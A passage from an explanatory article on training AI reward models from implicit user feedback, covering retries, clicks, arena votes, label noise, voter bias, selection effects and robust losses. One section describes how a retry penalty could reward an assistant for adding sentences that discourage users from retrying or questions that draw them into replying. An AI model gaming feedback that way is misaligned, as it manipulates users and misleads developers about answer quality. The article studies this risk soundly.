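*What to Edit Next* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied Joachims's rule to an AI assistant, Alibaba's Qwen App, which shows three suggestions for the next edit after creating an image. The team paired each suggestion that a user clicked with the unclicked ones displayed above it and ignored those below, so a click on the top suggestion produced no pair. They used the resulting 173,071 pairs to train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. They did not make pairs from retries. When they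 prepared their first set of training prompts, they merged consecutive copies of the same request as duplicates, noting that these usually came from retries.

After the team trained the policy with this reward model and four other rewards, experts rated the suggestions more highly, but the share that didn't fit the image rose from 3.0% to 3.7%. These suggestions might refer to an object that isn't in the picture or ask for a change that has already happened. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to the clicks, which reflect how appealing a suggestion is, not whether the app can carry it out. The increase is small, and the other rewards also changed the policy, so the clicks may not be the only cause. A better rule for interpreting clicks would not have helped, because users had to choose before they could see the edited image. Separately checking each suggestion against the image during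 training reduced the share to 0.9%.

### A pair or a penalty

A developer can also do without pairs and treat the retry itself as a black mark against the answer. Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with fictional characters and artificial friends, tried this in 2023. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, labelled an answer 0 if the user had regenerated it and 1 if not. They trained a reward model to predict the label, without matching the rejected answer to its replacement. The two methods lead to different losses:

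pair: −log σ(r(new) − r(old))

penalty: −log(1 − p) if the user retried, −log p if not

Here p is the model's estimated probability that the user will not regenerate the answer. A difficult prompt or an impatient user affects both scores in a pair equally, so the effect cancels out there but not in the penalty. For example, someone who asks for cat names may retry ten times for fun, and the penalty will then count every list except the last as a failure.

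The label 1 is also less reliable than it looks, because users don't retry every bad answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that users copy an answer only when they both like it and act on it. An answer that nobody copies may therefore still be good, and by the same logic an answer that nobody retries may be bad. If 30 out of 100 answers are bad and users retry only three of those 30, the other 97 answers get the label 1, including 27 bad ones. This would do little harm if users were equally likely to retry every bad answer, because good answers would still get fewer retries. But users are less likely to retry a wrong formula that looks right than one that is obviously broken.

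The penalty also rewards anything that keeps users from pressing the button. This could be a better answer, a closing sentence claiming that another attempt would give the same result, or a question that draws the user into replying. Even a change to the product can improve the score. In *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, a ChatGPT user found that they could no longer regenerate an answer after sending the next message. That change alone would reduce retries, and a developer who counted them would wrongly conclude that the answers had improved.

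Preference pairs can have the same problem. Suppose some answers contain the discouraging sentence and it always works. Users never retry those answers, so they never appear in a pair as the old answer. They can still appear as the new one, and if the developer always labels the new answer as preferred, the reward model would learn to favour the sentence, just as it would under the penalty. Only a label from the user's own comparison of the two answers prevents this, because a user who sees both can prefer the one without the sentence.

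The danger of discouraged retries is inferred from how the labels work. Chai's experiments show that penalizing retries can change what users do, but not whether this danger occurs in practice. Irvine and colleagues had the chatbot write four answers to each message and displayed the one the reward model scored highest. Over thirty days, they compared groups of new users assigned different reward models or none.

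| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| continue the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| not retry the answer | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All changes are relative to the group without a reward model. The model trained on retries hardly lengthened conversations in this test, but it kept about twice as many additional users as the model trained on continuation. Surprisingly, it was no better at preventing retries, which fell by about 8% in all three groups. In a separate, shorter test with 12 million training examples, the model trained on retry labels lengthened conversations by 20.6%, compared with 50.9% for the model trained on continuation labels.

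The gain in returning users suggests that the retry labels reflected something people liked, since users who were merely discouraged from retrying would have little reason to come back a month later. But the penalty also had little chance to go wrong in Chai's setup, because the reward model only chose among four answers from a chatbot that had never been trained to avoid retries. A sentence that discouraged retrying could reach the user only if the chatbot happened to write it. Reinforcement learning on the same labels would make such sentences more common whenever they reduced retries.

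## How much noise the labels carry

Assuming that users always prefer the new answer produces wrong labels even if every user judges perfectly. Real users also misjudge, and the effect on training depends on whether their mistakes follow a pattern. Some mistakes are random, as when a person in a hurry clicks either box, the answers are too alike to choose between, or the screen has no tie button and the user must pick a winner. Other mistakes mostly favor the same kind of answer, as when people who haven't tested two formulas tend to pick the one with the longer explanation.

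### Random flips

Suppose that 80% of users would prefer the correct one-line answer B to the friendly answer A after trying both, and that a share ε of clicks go to the wrong answer, whichever it is. B then collects the votes of people who prefer it and click correctly, plus those of people who prefer A and slip. If p is the share who really prefer B,

recorded win rate = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

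With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, B wins 68% of the recorded votes. The Bradley–Terry gap, which is the logarithm of wins divided by losses, falls from 1.39 to 0.75. B still wins most of the votes, and would at any ε below one half. Someone who clicks blindly picks the right answer half the time, so ε would be 0.2 if 40% of users clicked blindly and the rest made no mistakes.

The same flips shrink the gap most when preferences are strong. If 99% of users preferred B, the gap would fall from 4.6 to about 1.35, because with these flips no answer can win more than 80% of the votes.

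More data makes up for randomly flipped labels. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) calculated that a version of DPO that corrects for flips needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the probability that a label is flipped. That is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

With too few votes, random clicks can still reorder a ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took 55,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena, treated them as correct and replaced 10% of them with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one did not move. Together the three appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, so their ranks depended on few votes, and some of the movement would probably occur in any new sample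 of votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal also note that nobody knows what share of real arena voters click carelessly.

Careless votes are hard to pick out because careful people disagree too. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students unlimited time to judge answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. Agreement ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter that discarded votes against the majority would have thrown out many of these students' honest judgements.

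Arenas with a tie button suggest how often products without one force users to choose when they have no preference. In Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *SciArena*, researchers compared answers to questions about the scientific literature, and 11% of their 20,832 votes were ties or "both bad". The figure was 22% in Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *RSI Arena*, an experiment in which AI agents trained language models and people compared the results at a conference and online. If those voters had to choose an answer, random picks would only add noise, but a habit such as taking the more polished answer would bias the labels.

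### A lean that voters share

Suppose users make no random slips, but they add 2 points to the answer with the longer explanation before testing anything. For the spreadsheet question, this turns B's true advantage of 1.39 into a deficit of 0.61, and B wins only 35% of the votes. With 100 votes, the developer would estimate B's win rate as 35%, give or take 9 percentage points. With 10,000 votes, the margin would shrink to 1 percentage point, and the developer would be more confident that A is the better answer, even though B is.

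A bias toward longer answers can be hard to notice in totals. Suppose that in half the pairs the better answer is also the longer one, and it wins 97% of the votes. In the other half it is shorter and wins 35%. Overall, the better answer wins 66%, almost the same as the 68% that random flips produced. A developer who checked a sample of clicks against careful judgements would see similar error rates in the two cases. But a reward model trained on the biased votes would learn to prefer the longer answer in every pair where the shorter one was better.

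The usual tests of vote quality also check for carelessness. RSI Arena counted a vote only if the person had enough time to read both answers. In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed this and the other checks, and in the second, 1,319 of 1,444 did. The site also slipped in comparisons where one answer was off-topic. Someone clicking blindly would fail at least half of these, but voters passed 100 of 102 in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. The voters were evidently reading, but the longer answer still won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. Longer answers may often deserve to win, but attention checks can't show whether these did.

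Standards can also rise across voters over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so an influx of fussier voters doesn't fully explain the increase, and it rose when they controlled for the kind of prompt. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, so voters had become harder to please without changing which model they preferred.

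A developer can probably combine side-by-side choices from different years, while a label that judges one answer by itself, such as Chai's retry label, may become stricter over time even if the model stays the same. Because the drift was similar for all models, Chen and colleagues estimated it from other models' pairs and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

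### Checking voters against experts

To measure errors directly, researchers have asked experts to judge the same pairs again. In early 2024, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students relabel 160 Chatbot Arena pairs in which GPT-4-Turbo was compared with one of two weaker models. The students didn't know which model wrote which answer, and spent three to five minutes on each pair, checking facts with a search engine. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes an arena where visitors can run the code the models write. Two programmers with more than five years' experience relabelled 470 of its conversations, running all the code and taking up to ten minutes on each.

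An agreement rate understates how often voters are right, since the experts make mistakes too. If a voter errs at rate v and an expert at rate e, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − v)(1 − e) + ve

The experts' agreement with each other gives e, and their agreement with the voters then gives v. The last column of the table contains estimates made this way, using the average of the two experts' agreement with voters.

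| Comparison | Voters and each expert | The two experts | Implied voter error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 22% |
| GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 13% |
| Code in BigCodeArena | 80.4%, 86.0% | 83.2% | 9% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. In BigCodeArena, voters agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. This may be because voters could run the code, and a broken program is easier to notice than a false date. But its voters may also be more expert than the average Chatbot Arena voter.

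The estimates assume that every pair has a right answer, so they are too high where tastes differ. They also assume that voters and experts don't make the same mistakes. If both choose the worse answer because it is fluent, the error counts as agreement and the estimate is too low.

For some questions, people may not agree much on which answer is better. *Ideation Arena* (2026) asked 105 researchers to compare research ideas written by language models. Two researchers who judged the same pair agreed on its overall quality 56.8% of the time. A second measure, which corrects for chance, was about 0.60 out of 1, so the low percentage may partly reflect how the study counts ties. Even so, a user's choice between two business plans is unlikely to be as reliable a label as a choice between two programs.

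### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows ε can allow for it in training. Let L(chosen, rejected) be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair, and L(rejected, chosen) the loss for the same pair with the label reversed. One correction, called label smoothing, uses a weighted average of the two:

(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) + ε L(rejected, chosen)

With ε at 0.2, the training program assumes that each click has an 80% chance of marking the better answer. Once the policy's implied probability reaches 80%, training on that click stops raising it, so a single careless click can't raise the probability close to 100%.

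This limits the damage of a flip but doesn't undo flips on average. Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a loss that does, by subtracting the expected contribution of the flipped labels and rescaling what is left:

[(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier example, the truly better answer has a probability of 73%, so the ordinary loss is 0.31 with the right label and 1.31 with the wrong one. If the user clicks correctly, the new loss is (0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 1.31) / 0.6, or about −0.02. If the user clicks the wrong answer, swapping the two losses in that formula gives about 1.65. Four in five clicks are correct, so the new loss averages 0.31, the same as with clean labels, and statisticians therefore call it unbiased.

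For the earlier example, in which 80% of users really prefer B and 68% of clicks go to it, a policy with plenty of votes on the pair would end up here:

| Loss | Fitted probability that B wins | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68% | 0.75 |
| Label smoothing | 61% | 0.44 |
| Unbiased loss | 80% | 1.39 |

Label smoothing further shrinks a gap that flipped labels have already reduced. The unbiased loss restores the gap, but it also increases the effect of each flipped label in the wrong direction. In ordinary DPO, a pair's influence fades as the policy favours the chosen answer more strongly. The unbiased loss adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to that influence, which is one third at ε = 0.2, so the influence never falls below that amount. In product data, where most pairs appear only once, a developer would probably have to stop training early to avoid memorising wrong labels.

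Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on a small model, GPT-2 large, that completed film reviews. They used an automatic sentiment classifier to supply the true preferences, then reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the model trained with the unbiased loss scored an average of 0.99 out of 1, the same as training on clean labels. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. This test favoured the unbiased loss, because the researchers had created exactly the kind of noise it is designed to correct. In another test, they trained Llama-2-7b on a public set of human preferences and assumed that ε was 0.1. The unbiased loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

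### What a developer has to know about ε

The votes alone are not enough to estimate ε, because a recorded win rate of 68% could come from a 68% preference with no flips or an 80% preference with one click in five flipped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, while *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20% to 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values of ε and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. That requires some clean labels, since a model that reproduces users' mistakes will score best if the held-out clicks contain the same mistakes.

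Guessing the wrong noise rate ε can harm training. If the true rate is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.2, an 80% preference produces a recorded win rate of 74%, which the unbiased loss turns into 90%. A 95% preference would become an impossible 110%, and training would push the score gap up without limit. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, because the clicks no longer contain any information about which answer people prefer.

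Assuming that all users have the same error rate is also a strong assumption. *RE-PO*, which proposes another robust training method, lists varying expertise and low-effort feedback among the sources of label noise. Suppose half of an assistant's users get 5% of their clicks wrong and the other half 35%, for an average of 20%. If the careful half mostly ask about code, the careless half mostly ask about cooking, and the true preference is 80% in both subjects, correcting for a 20% error rate will give estimates of 95% for code and 65% for cooking. The developer would wrongly conclude that users care much more about the difference between answers to coding questions than to cooking questions.

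*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped from the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is to the model, and the gap between the model's own scores for the two answers. A pair with an estimated probability of 50% has no influence on training. Above 50%, training can reverse the label.

This fits the idea that people make more mistakes on long or difficult text. But Xu and colleagues chose features that stay the same when the two answers swap places. For example, their method uses the size of the difference in length, but not which answer is longer. It can therefore learn that users make more mistakes when the lengths differ a lot, but not that the mistakes favour the longer answer. The method also relies on neural networks learning general patterns before they memorise individual errors. A bias that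 most users share is a general pattern too, so the model may learn it early and then treat the correct labels as the flipped ones.

### Written complaints as a training signal

Some labels that look like noise may reflect information that the model checking them lacks. On SciArena, the best language model judge picked the same answer as the human voter only 65.1% of the time. The mismatch could come from noisy votes, or from knowledge that the voting researchers had and the judge lacked. Two studies of written feedback disagree over these same two explanations.

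Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched for feedback on earlier answers in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations mentioned above, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from the Chatbot Arena site. Feedback made up more than half of users' messages later in long conversations, and most of it was negative. Praise was rare and an unreliable sign of a good answer. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, it often came from people who had got the model to produce something harmful and wanted it to continue.

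To test the complaints as training data, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticised answers, either from the original prompt alone or with the complaint as well. They then trained two small models on the rewritten answers. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. With conversations from WildChat, the scores were:

| Model and benchmark | Rewritten from the prompt alone | Rewritten with the complaint |
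|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training on the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the complex ones. With the arena conversations, WildBench scores fell again, while on MT-Bench one model improved slightly and the other did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely. Some of the noise probably came from their automatic feedback detector. On complete conversations labeled by hand, only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found 36% of the actual feedback.

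Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the grading is at fault. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard prompts. For example, they changed a database command that deleted inactive accounts so that it deleted every account. A larger and a smaller model then revised the answers, with or without a simulated complaint. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it. On 1,000 real complaints, the larger model resolved 89% of the issues with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller model resolved 53% and 26%.

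They then took the cases where the problem was fixed only in the revision made with the complaint, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the two revisions. On the real conversations, it chose the fixed answer 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller one's. It did worst on problems that models could not fix unaided, and it tended to favour revisions that improved the style. If GPT-4 had the same weakness, Liu and colleagues' benchmarks could have missed real improvements, especially on the harder WildBench requests.

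That is plausible, but it does not settle the dispute. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised individual answers and didn't train a model on them, so they haven't shown that the fall on WildBench was a grading error. Their measure of success also favours the complaint, because a language model judged whether each revision had dealt with it, and one of the two revisions had been written with the complaint in view. The model's judgements agreed well with those of human checkers on the planted errors (0.81, where 0 is chance), but much less on the real complaints (0.24).

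A difference in the data may explain part of the conflict. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that applied only to one person, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Their filter kept 47.9% of the real complaints. Liu and colleagues did not filter theirs this way, so their models may have learned to add things that most users hadn't asked for. Complaints probably contain useful information about the answer they respond to, but the benefit of training on them in bulk remains unproven.

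A retry or a vote contains less information than a written complaint. The nearest equivalent in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments was a message saying only that the answer was wrong. The researchers had planted an error in every answer, and this message raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 89.7% for the larger model and from 49.2% to 59.5% for the smaller one. The message was therefore always justified, whereas a user may retry without having a complaint.

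## Which users and conversations supply the data

Most answers get no feedback, and the people who respond may differ from those who don't. This self-selection happens at three points: people choose a product, they decide whether to respond to a feedback request, and only some conversations prompt a click. Removing careless clicks doesn't correct for any of these.

### From choosing a product to clicking a button

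A company can learn only from its own users. The Information reported that 73% of ChatGPT queries were unrelated to work in mid-2025, up from 53% a year earlier, and coding made up only 4.2% of use. More than half of Claude's users used it for work such as coding or business operations. Even if each company sampled its users at random, OpenAI would learn mostly about everyday questions, and Anthropic would learn more about professional tasks.

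Disappointed users also tend to leave. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google, using a language model to rate the tone of their messages. Developers who didn't return over the following four weeks tended to have written more negatively, although the correlation was weak (0.15). At Meta, Han and colleagues found that a 10-percentage-point higher share of thumbs-down in a new user's first-day feedback went with 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. Neither result proves that bad answers drove people away, but feedback collected over a year probably over-represents people who were satisfied enough to stay.

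There is less evidence on who answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, set out to survey ChatGPT users who had submitted feedback. Of their 526 respondents, 78% were between 18 and 34 and 63% were men, but the skew may come from ChatGPT's early audience or from recruiting through social media, AI forums and a paid survey site. They also mention a feedback contest OpenAI ran in ChatGPT's first weeks. Winners received $500 in API credits, a prize that mainly appeals to people who build software.

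Feedback also varies with the topic of conversation. Meta's users can put a heart on a message, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. According to Han and colleagues, the hearts cluster in recommendations, personal writing and chats in which people bond with the AI, and users often add one to end a conversation warmly. They seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when it is justified, so a reward model trained on the hearts sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped, and the team relied on a separate safety reward instead.

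Other signals over-represent conversations that go badly. Retries, for example, disproportionately follow answers the user disliked. In Nam and colleagues' data, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones, so a developer who collects complaints gets many long conversations that went badly.

### Where the 1–3% figure comes from

Articles about AI products often state that users rate 1–3% of interactions. tianpan.co's *Why Your Thumbs-Down Data Is Lying to You* (2026) presents this as a consistent finding across AI applications, but gives no data and doesn't connect any of the links at its end to the number. Miguelañez's *Feedback Collection UX*, published by a company that sells feedback tools, gives the same range without a source and later puts the rate for thumbs buttons at 4–8%.

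Nam and colleagues found that developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), and that these ratings came from about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%). For this tool, the popular range is about right as a share of conversations but too high as a share of answers. The study excluded anyone who had made ten or fewer requests in nine weeks, roughly half of all users, so the rate among light users is unknown.

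tianpan.co also asserts that the people who rate answers are mostly enthusiasts and users who have just hit a bad failure. The Google data offer only limited support for the second group. About 8% of turns, or some 2,900, had a clearly positive or negative tone, and most of those were negative. Only 32 of them also had a thumbs rating. That is about 1%, somewhat above the overall rate, but even people who were annoyed enough to complain in writing almost always ignored the button.

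Arena visitors give feedback far more often than Google's developers do. Termignon and colleagues don't report how many compar:IA conversations end in a vote, but their totals of 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes allow a rough estimate. Each conversation contains at least one prompt, so there were at most 600,000 conversations, and at least 42% ended in a vote. The share could be lower, because one passage in the paper seems to include reactions to individual messages in the 250,000. The 42% estimate is about twenty times the 2% of conversations that Google's developers rated. People come to compar:IA to compare answers, and they have to give feedback to find out which models wrote them.

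### Who votes in the arenas

Voters can be atypical even when the response rate is high. Chiang and colleagues expected Chatbot Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Consistent with that, voting jumped whenever the site added a model or updated its ranking. By March 2024, the site had recorded more than a million user visits and had 90,000 voters. Some visitors came only to chat with a single model, which didn't involve a vote.

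compar:IA also attracts people who are already interested in AI, and its work with schools shapes the topics. Science, technology and education account for 32% of the topic labels, law for 3.5% and health for 3.2%. Termignon and colleagues suspect that visitors hold back confidential or work-related questions because the site may publish them. It doesn't ask for age, occupation or region, so nobody can check how far its voters differ from the French public, or reweight the votes to match it.

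A few heavy voters could also dominate the results. Chatbot Arena's users cast an average of 2.7 votes each, but Chiang and colleagues don't report how the votes were distributed among them. If just 1% of the voters had cast 50 votes each, they would have supplied nearly a fifth of the total. At least 25 ordinary users did cast 50 or more votes each, and the team picked them for one of its tests.

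That test was meant to detect abnormal voting, including deliberate attempts to push a model up or down the ranking. Such votes act like a shared bias among voters, because they all favour the same side. If 1,000 honest votes split evenly between two models, 50 coordinated votes for one of them raise its win rate to 52.4%. That is about the largest margin by which any new version of Meta's characters beat the previous one.

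Hiding the models' names makes manipulation harder, though someone may still recognise a model by its style. As a second defence, Chiang and colleagues compared each user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flagged users whose votes were too unusual overall. They tested this on 25 ordinary users and 25 others whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" sent a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, the method caught 13 of the 25 abnormal users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. Those it missed had behaved normally some of the time. A careful manipulator would probably do the same, and an honest voter with unusual tastes might be flagged. The test does not measure how much deliberate manipulation there is.

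### A tenth of the public with half the votes

Even when everyone votes honestly, the result can be far from what the public wants. Suppose an assistant drafts two letters to a landlord. Answer A is in plain English and answer B is full of legal references. Casual users make up 90% of the public, and 70% of them prefer A. Enthusiasts make up the other 10%, and only 30% of them prefer A. Casual users answer the question 1% of the time and enthusiasts 9% of the time. Among 10,000 people:

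| Group | People | People who prefer A | Votes | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 9,000 | 6,300 | 90 | 63 |
| Enthusiasts | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 27 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,600 | 180 | 90 |

The public prefers A by 66% to 34%, but the votes are tied and would stay tied with a million people. A reward model trained on these votes would score the two letters equally, although their Bradley–Terry scores should differ by 0.66.

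The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each vote by one divided by the propensity, the probability that the person gives feedback. A casual user's vote then counts as 100 and an enthusiast's as about 11, because each stands for that many people. Answer A gets 63 × 100 + 27 × 11.1, or 6,600 out of 10,000, which is the correct 66%. However, the 180 weighted votes give only about as much precision as 110 votes from a random sample.

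Chatbot Arena weights model pairs by the same method, which works well there because the team sets the probability of showing each pair and none is zero. No one sets the probability that a person votes, so developers have to estimate it from what they know about users, such as how often they use the product.

The weighted estimate can easily be wrong if users' preferences affect whether they answer. Suppose casual users who prefer B are twice as likely to answer as those who prefer A, perhaps because plain letters annoy them. Only 54% of casual users' votes then go to A, and weighting the two groups correctly gives 51% instead of 66%. Casual users who prefer B are still overrepresented because the weights only correct the balance between casual users and enthusiasts.

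In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) weight raters to represent US adults. They use a public dataset that includes the raters' demographics, and set up a lottery for panels of 145 raters who match that population on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. A rater's weight is their chance of being drawn, so people from groups that are scarce in the data count for more. Making more comparisons does not increase a rater's weight, so the method also limits the influence of heavy voters.

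Models trained with these weights matched 75 principles written by a representative US panel more closely than models trained on the unweighted data did. Models trained on a single panel drawn from the lottery matched them more closely still, despite using less data. But the lottery matches each attribute separately, so a panel can have the right number of older people and the right number of people without a degree, yet too few older people without a degree. A panel also can't represent people who have made no comparisons.

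### When silence is not a dislike

A missing vote in a side-by-side choice is just missing data. Hearts and copying are harder to interpret, because a developer may treat their absence as a negative judgement. Han and colleagues did this when they labelled every message without a heart as 0, although users give hearts to very few good answers.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a method called ImplicitRM that separates liking an answer from acting on it:

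recorded feedback = preference × action

Both factors are either 0 or 1, so the product records a copy, for example, only if both are 1. Every answer belongs to one of four groups, but only the first can be identified from the records. Suppose users like 80% of answers both to factual questions and in open-ended chat. They copy 90% of the factual answers they like, but only 10% of the chat answers they like. Among the answers nobody copied, the groups have these shares:

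| Group | Likes the answer | Inclined to copy | Factual questions | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | None, since the user copied it | None, since the user copied it |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | 64% | 2% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | 29% | 78% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | 7% | 20% |

An uncopied factual answer is therefore probably a bad one, while an uncopied chat answer is probably fine. If p is the probability that the user likes the answer and t the probability that they are inclined to copy, the probability that they liked an answer they didn't copy is

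w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

ImplicitRM trains one estimator for p, which becomes the reward model, and another for t. A copied answer counts fully as liked (w = 1). An uncopied one counts partly as liked and partly as disliked:

loss = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

The estimator for t has a similar loss, based on the probability that the user was inclined to copy. Training alternates between calculating the group probabilities from the current estimates and using those probabilities to improve both estimators.

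If the group probabilities are correct, the loss is unbiased: on average, it equals the loss computed from every user's true preference. This is because copies occur with probability pt and have weight 1, and other cases occur with probability 1 − pt and have weight w, so the average weight is pt + p(1 − t) = p.

That condition is hard to meet because the group probabilities depend on p and t, which the method is trying to estimate. A copy rate of 8% could mean that users like 80% of answers and are inclined to copy 10%, or that they like 10% and are inclined to copy 80%. Swapping p and t leaves the predicted copy rate unchanged, so copying data alone isn't enough to tell which is which. The derivation also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, users who like the answer are no more inclined to act than those who don't.

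Still, the method did well in experiments. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Basic inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

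Inverse propensity weighting did poorly partly because the researchers had to adapt it to this task by counting silence as dislike. It might still work on side-by-side choices, where every vote has a winner and a loser. The researchers also used some of the reward models to train language models to refuse harmful requests. One language model gave safe answers to 93% of the prompts in a standard test when trained with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% when trained with a reward model that counted silence as dislike.

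However, the researchers simulated all the user feedback, starting from datasets that already had quality or safety labels. In UltraFeedback, those labels came from GPT-4. The researchers set the probability that a simulated user would act at 1 for good answers and 0.5 for bad ones, then hid or revealed some of the positive feedback to reach the rate they wanted. The probability didn't depend on the type of conversation, so the experiments did not test the contrast between factual questions and chat that motivates the method. The lowest feedback rate the researchers tried was 10% of good answers, far above the rates for thumbs at Google or hearts at Meta. ImplicitRM had its largest advantage at that rate, which is encouraging, but it is still unknown whether it works on real product logs.

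### People who never answer

ImplicitRM estimates p and t from the prompt and the answer, without information about the user. It may therefore correct for conversations in which people rarely copy, but not for users who copy more than others. If nobody copies in some type of conversation, t is 0 and w equals p. The training target is then the model's existing estimate, so the model learns nothing from those conversations, and its estimates for them depend on what it learns from other conversations.

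Inverse propensity weighting has the same limit, because a person with a propensity of zero never casts a vote to weight. In the landlord example, suppose another group, a tenth of the public, never answers, and 66% of everyone else prefers A. Support for A could then be anywhere from 59% to 69%, depending on how many of the silent group prefer it. To narrow that range, the developer has to either assume that the silent users resemble some of the others or get some of the silent users to answer, perhaps by paying a random sample.

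### Asking at random

A product can avoid part of the problem by choosing at random when to show two answers, so that the user's mood or the quality of an earlier answer doesn't determine which conversations enter the sample. The company also knows whom it asked, so it can calculate each group's response rate (for example, 1% for casual users and 9% for enthusiasts) and weight their choices accordingly.

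Side-by-side prompts still can't reach people who use another product or have already left. Users who do see a prompt can ignore it, and their reasons may be related to their preference, as with the casual users who disliked plain letters.

The data also depend on whether the company samples prompts or users. If every prompt has the same chance of triggering a comparison, someone who sends 100 prompts a week will see fifty times as many comparisons as someone who sends two. This is reasonable if the company wants to improve the average answer. If it wants to satisfy the average user, it should sample users first and then pick one prompt from each.

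Making the question compulsory would make the voters more representative, because more of the people who now ignore it would answer. But some of them would click on either answer just to continue, which would make the votes noisier.

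## How delivery and layout change the choice

The same person can choose differently between the same two answers depending on how fast each one appears and where it sits on the screen. These presentation effects come from how an answer looks or arrives, not from its content. The strongest evidence on delivery comes from a cost-saving measure on compar:IA that didn't work as its developers intended.

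### Stored answers on compar:IA

In March 2026, compar:IA began to store models' first answers so that it didn't have to pay for a new one every time someone typed the same prompt. When the store held an answer from the chosen model, the site chose at random between requesting a new answer, which appeared on screen as the model generated it, and replaying a stored one. It made a separate draw for each side of the screen.

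Replays were supposed to look like normal writing, with the text arriving in about fifteen pieces and a short pause after each. But the server cut the pause short whenever the other model produced text. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer to the same set of prompts. So one side of the screen filled almost at once, usually while the other model was still writing.

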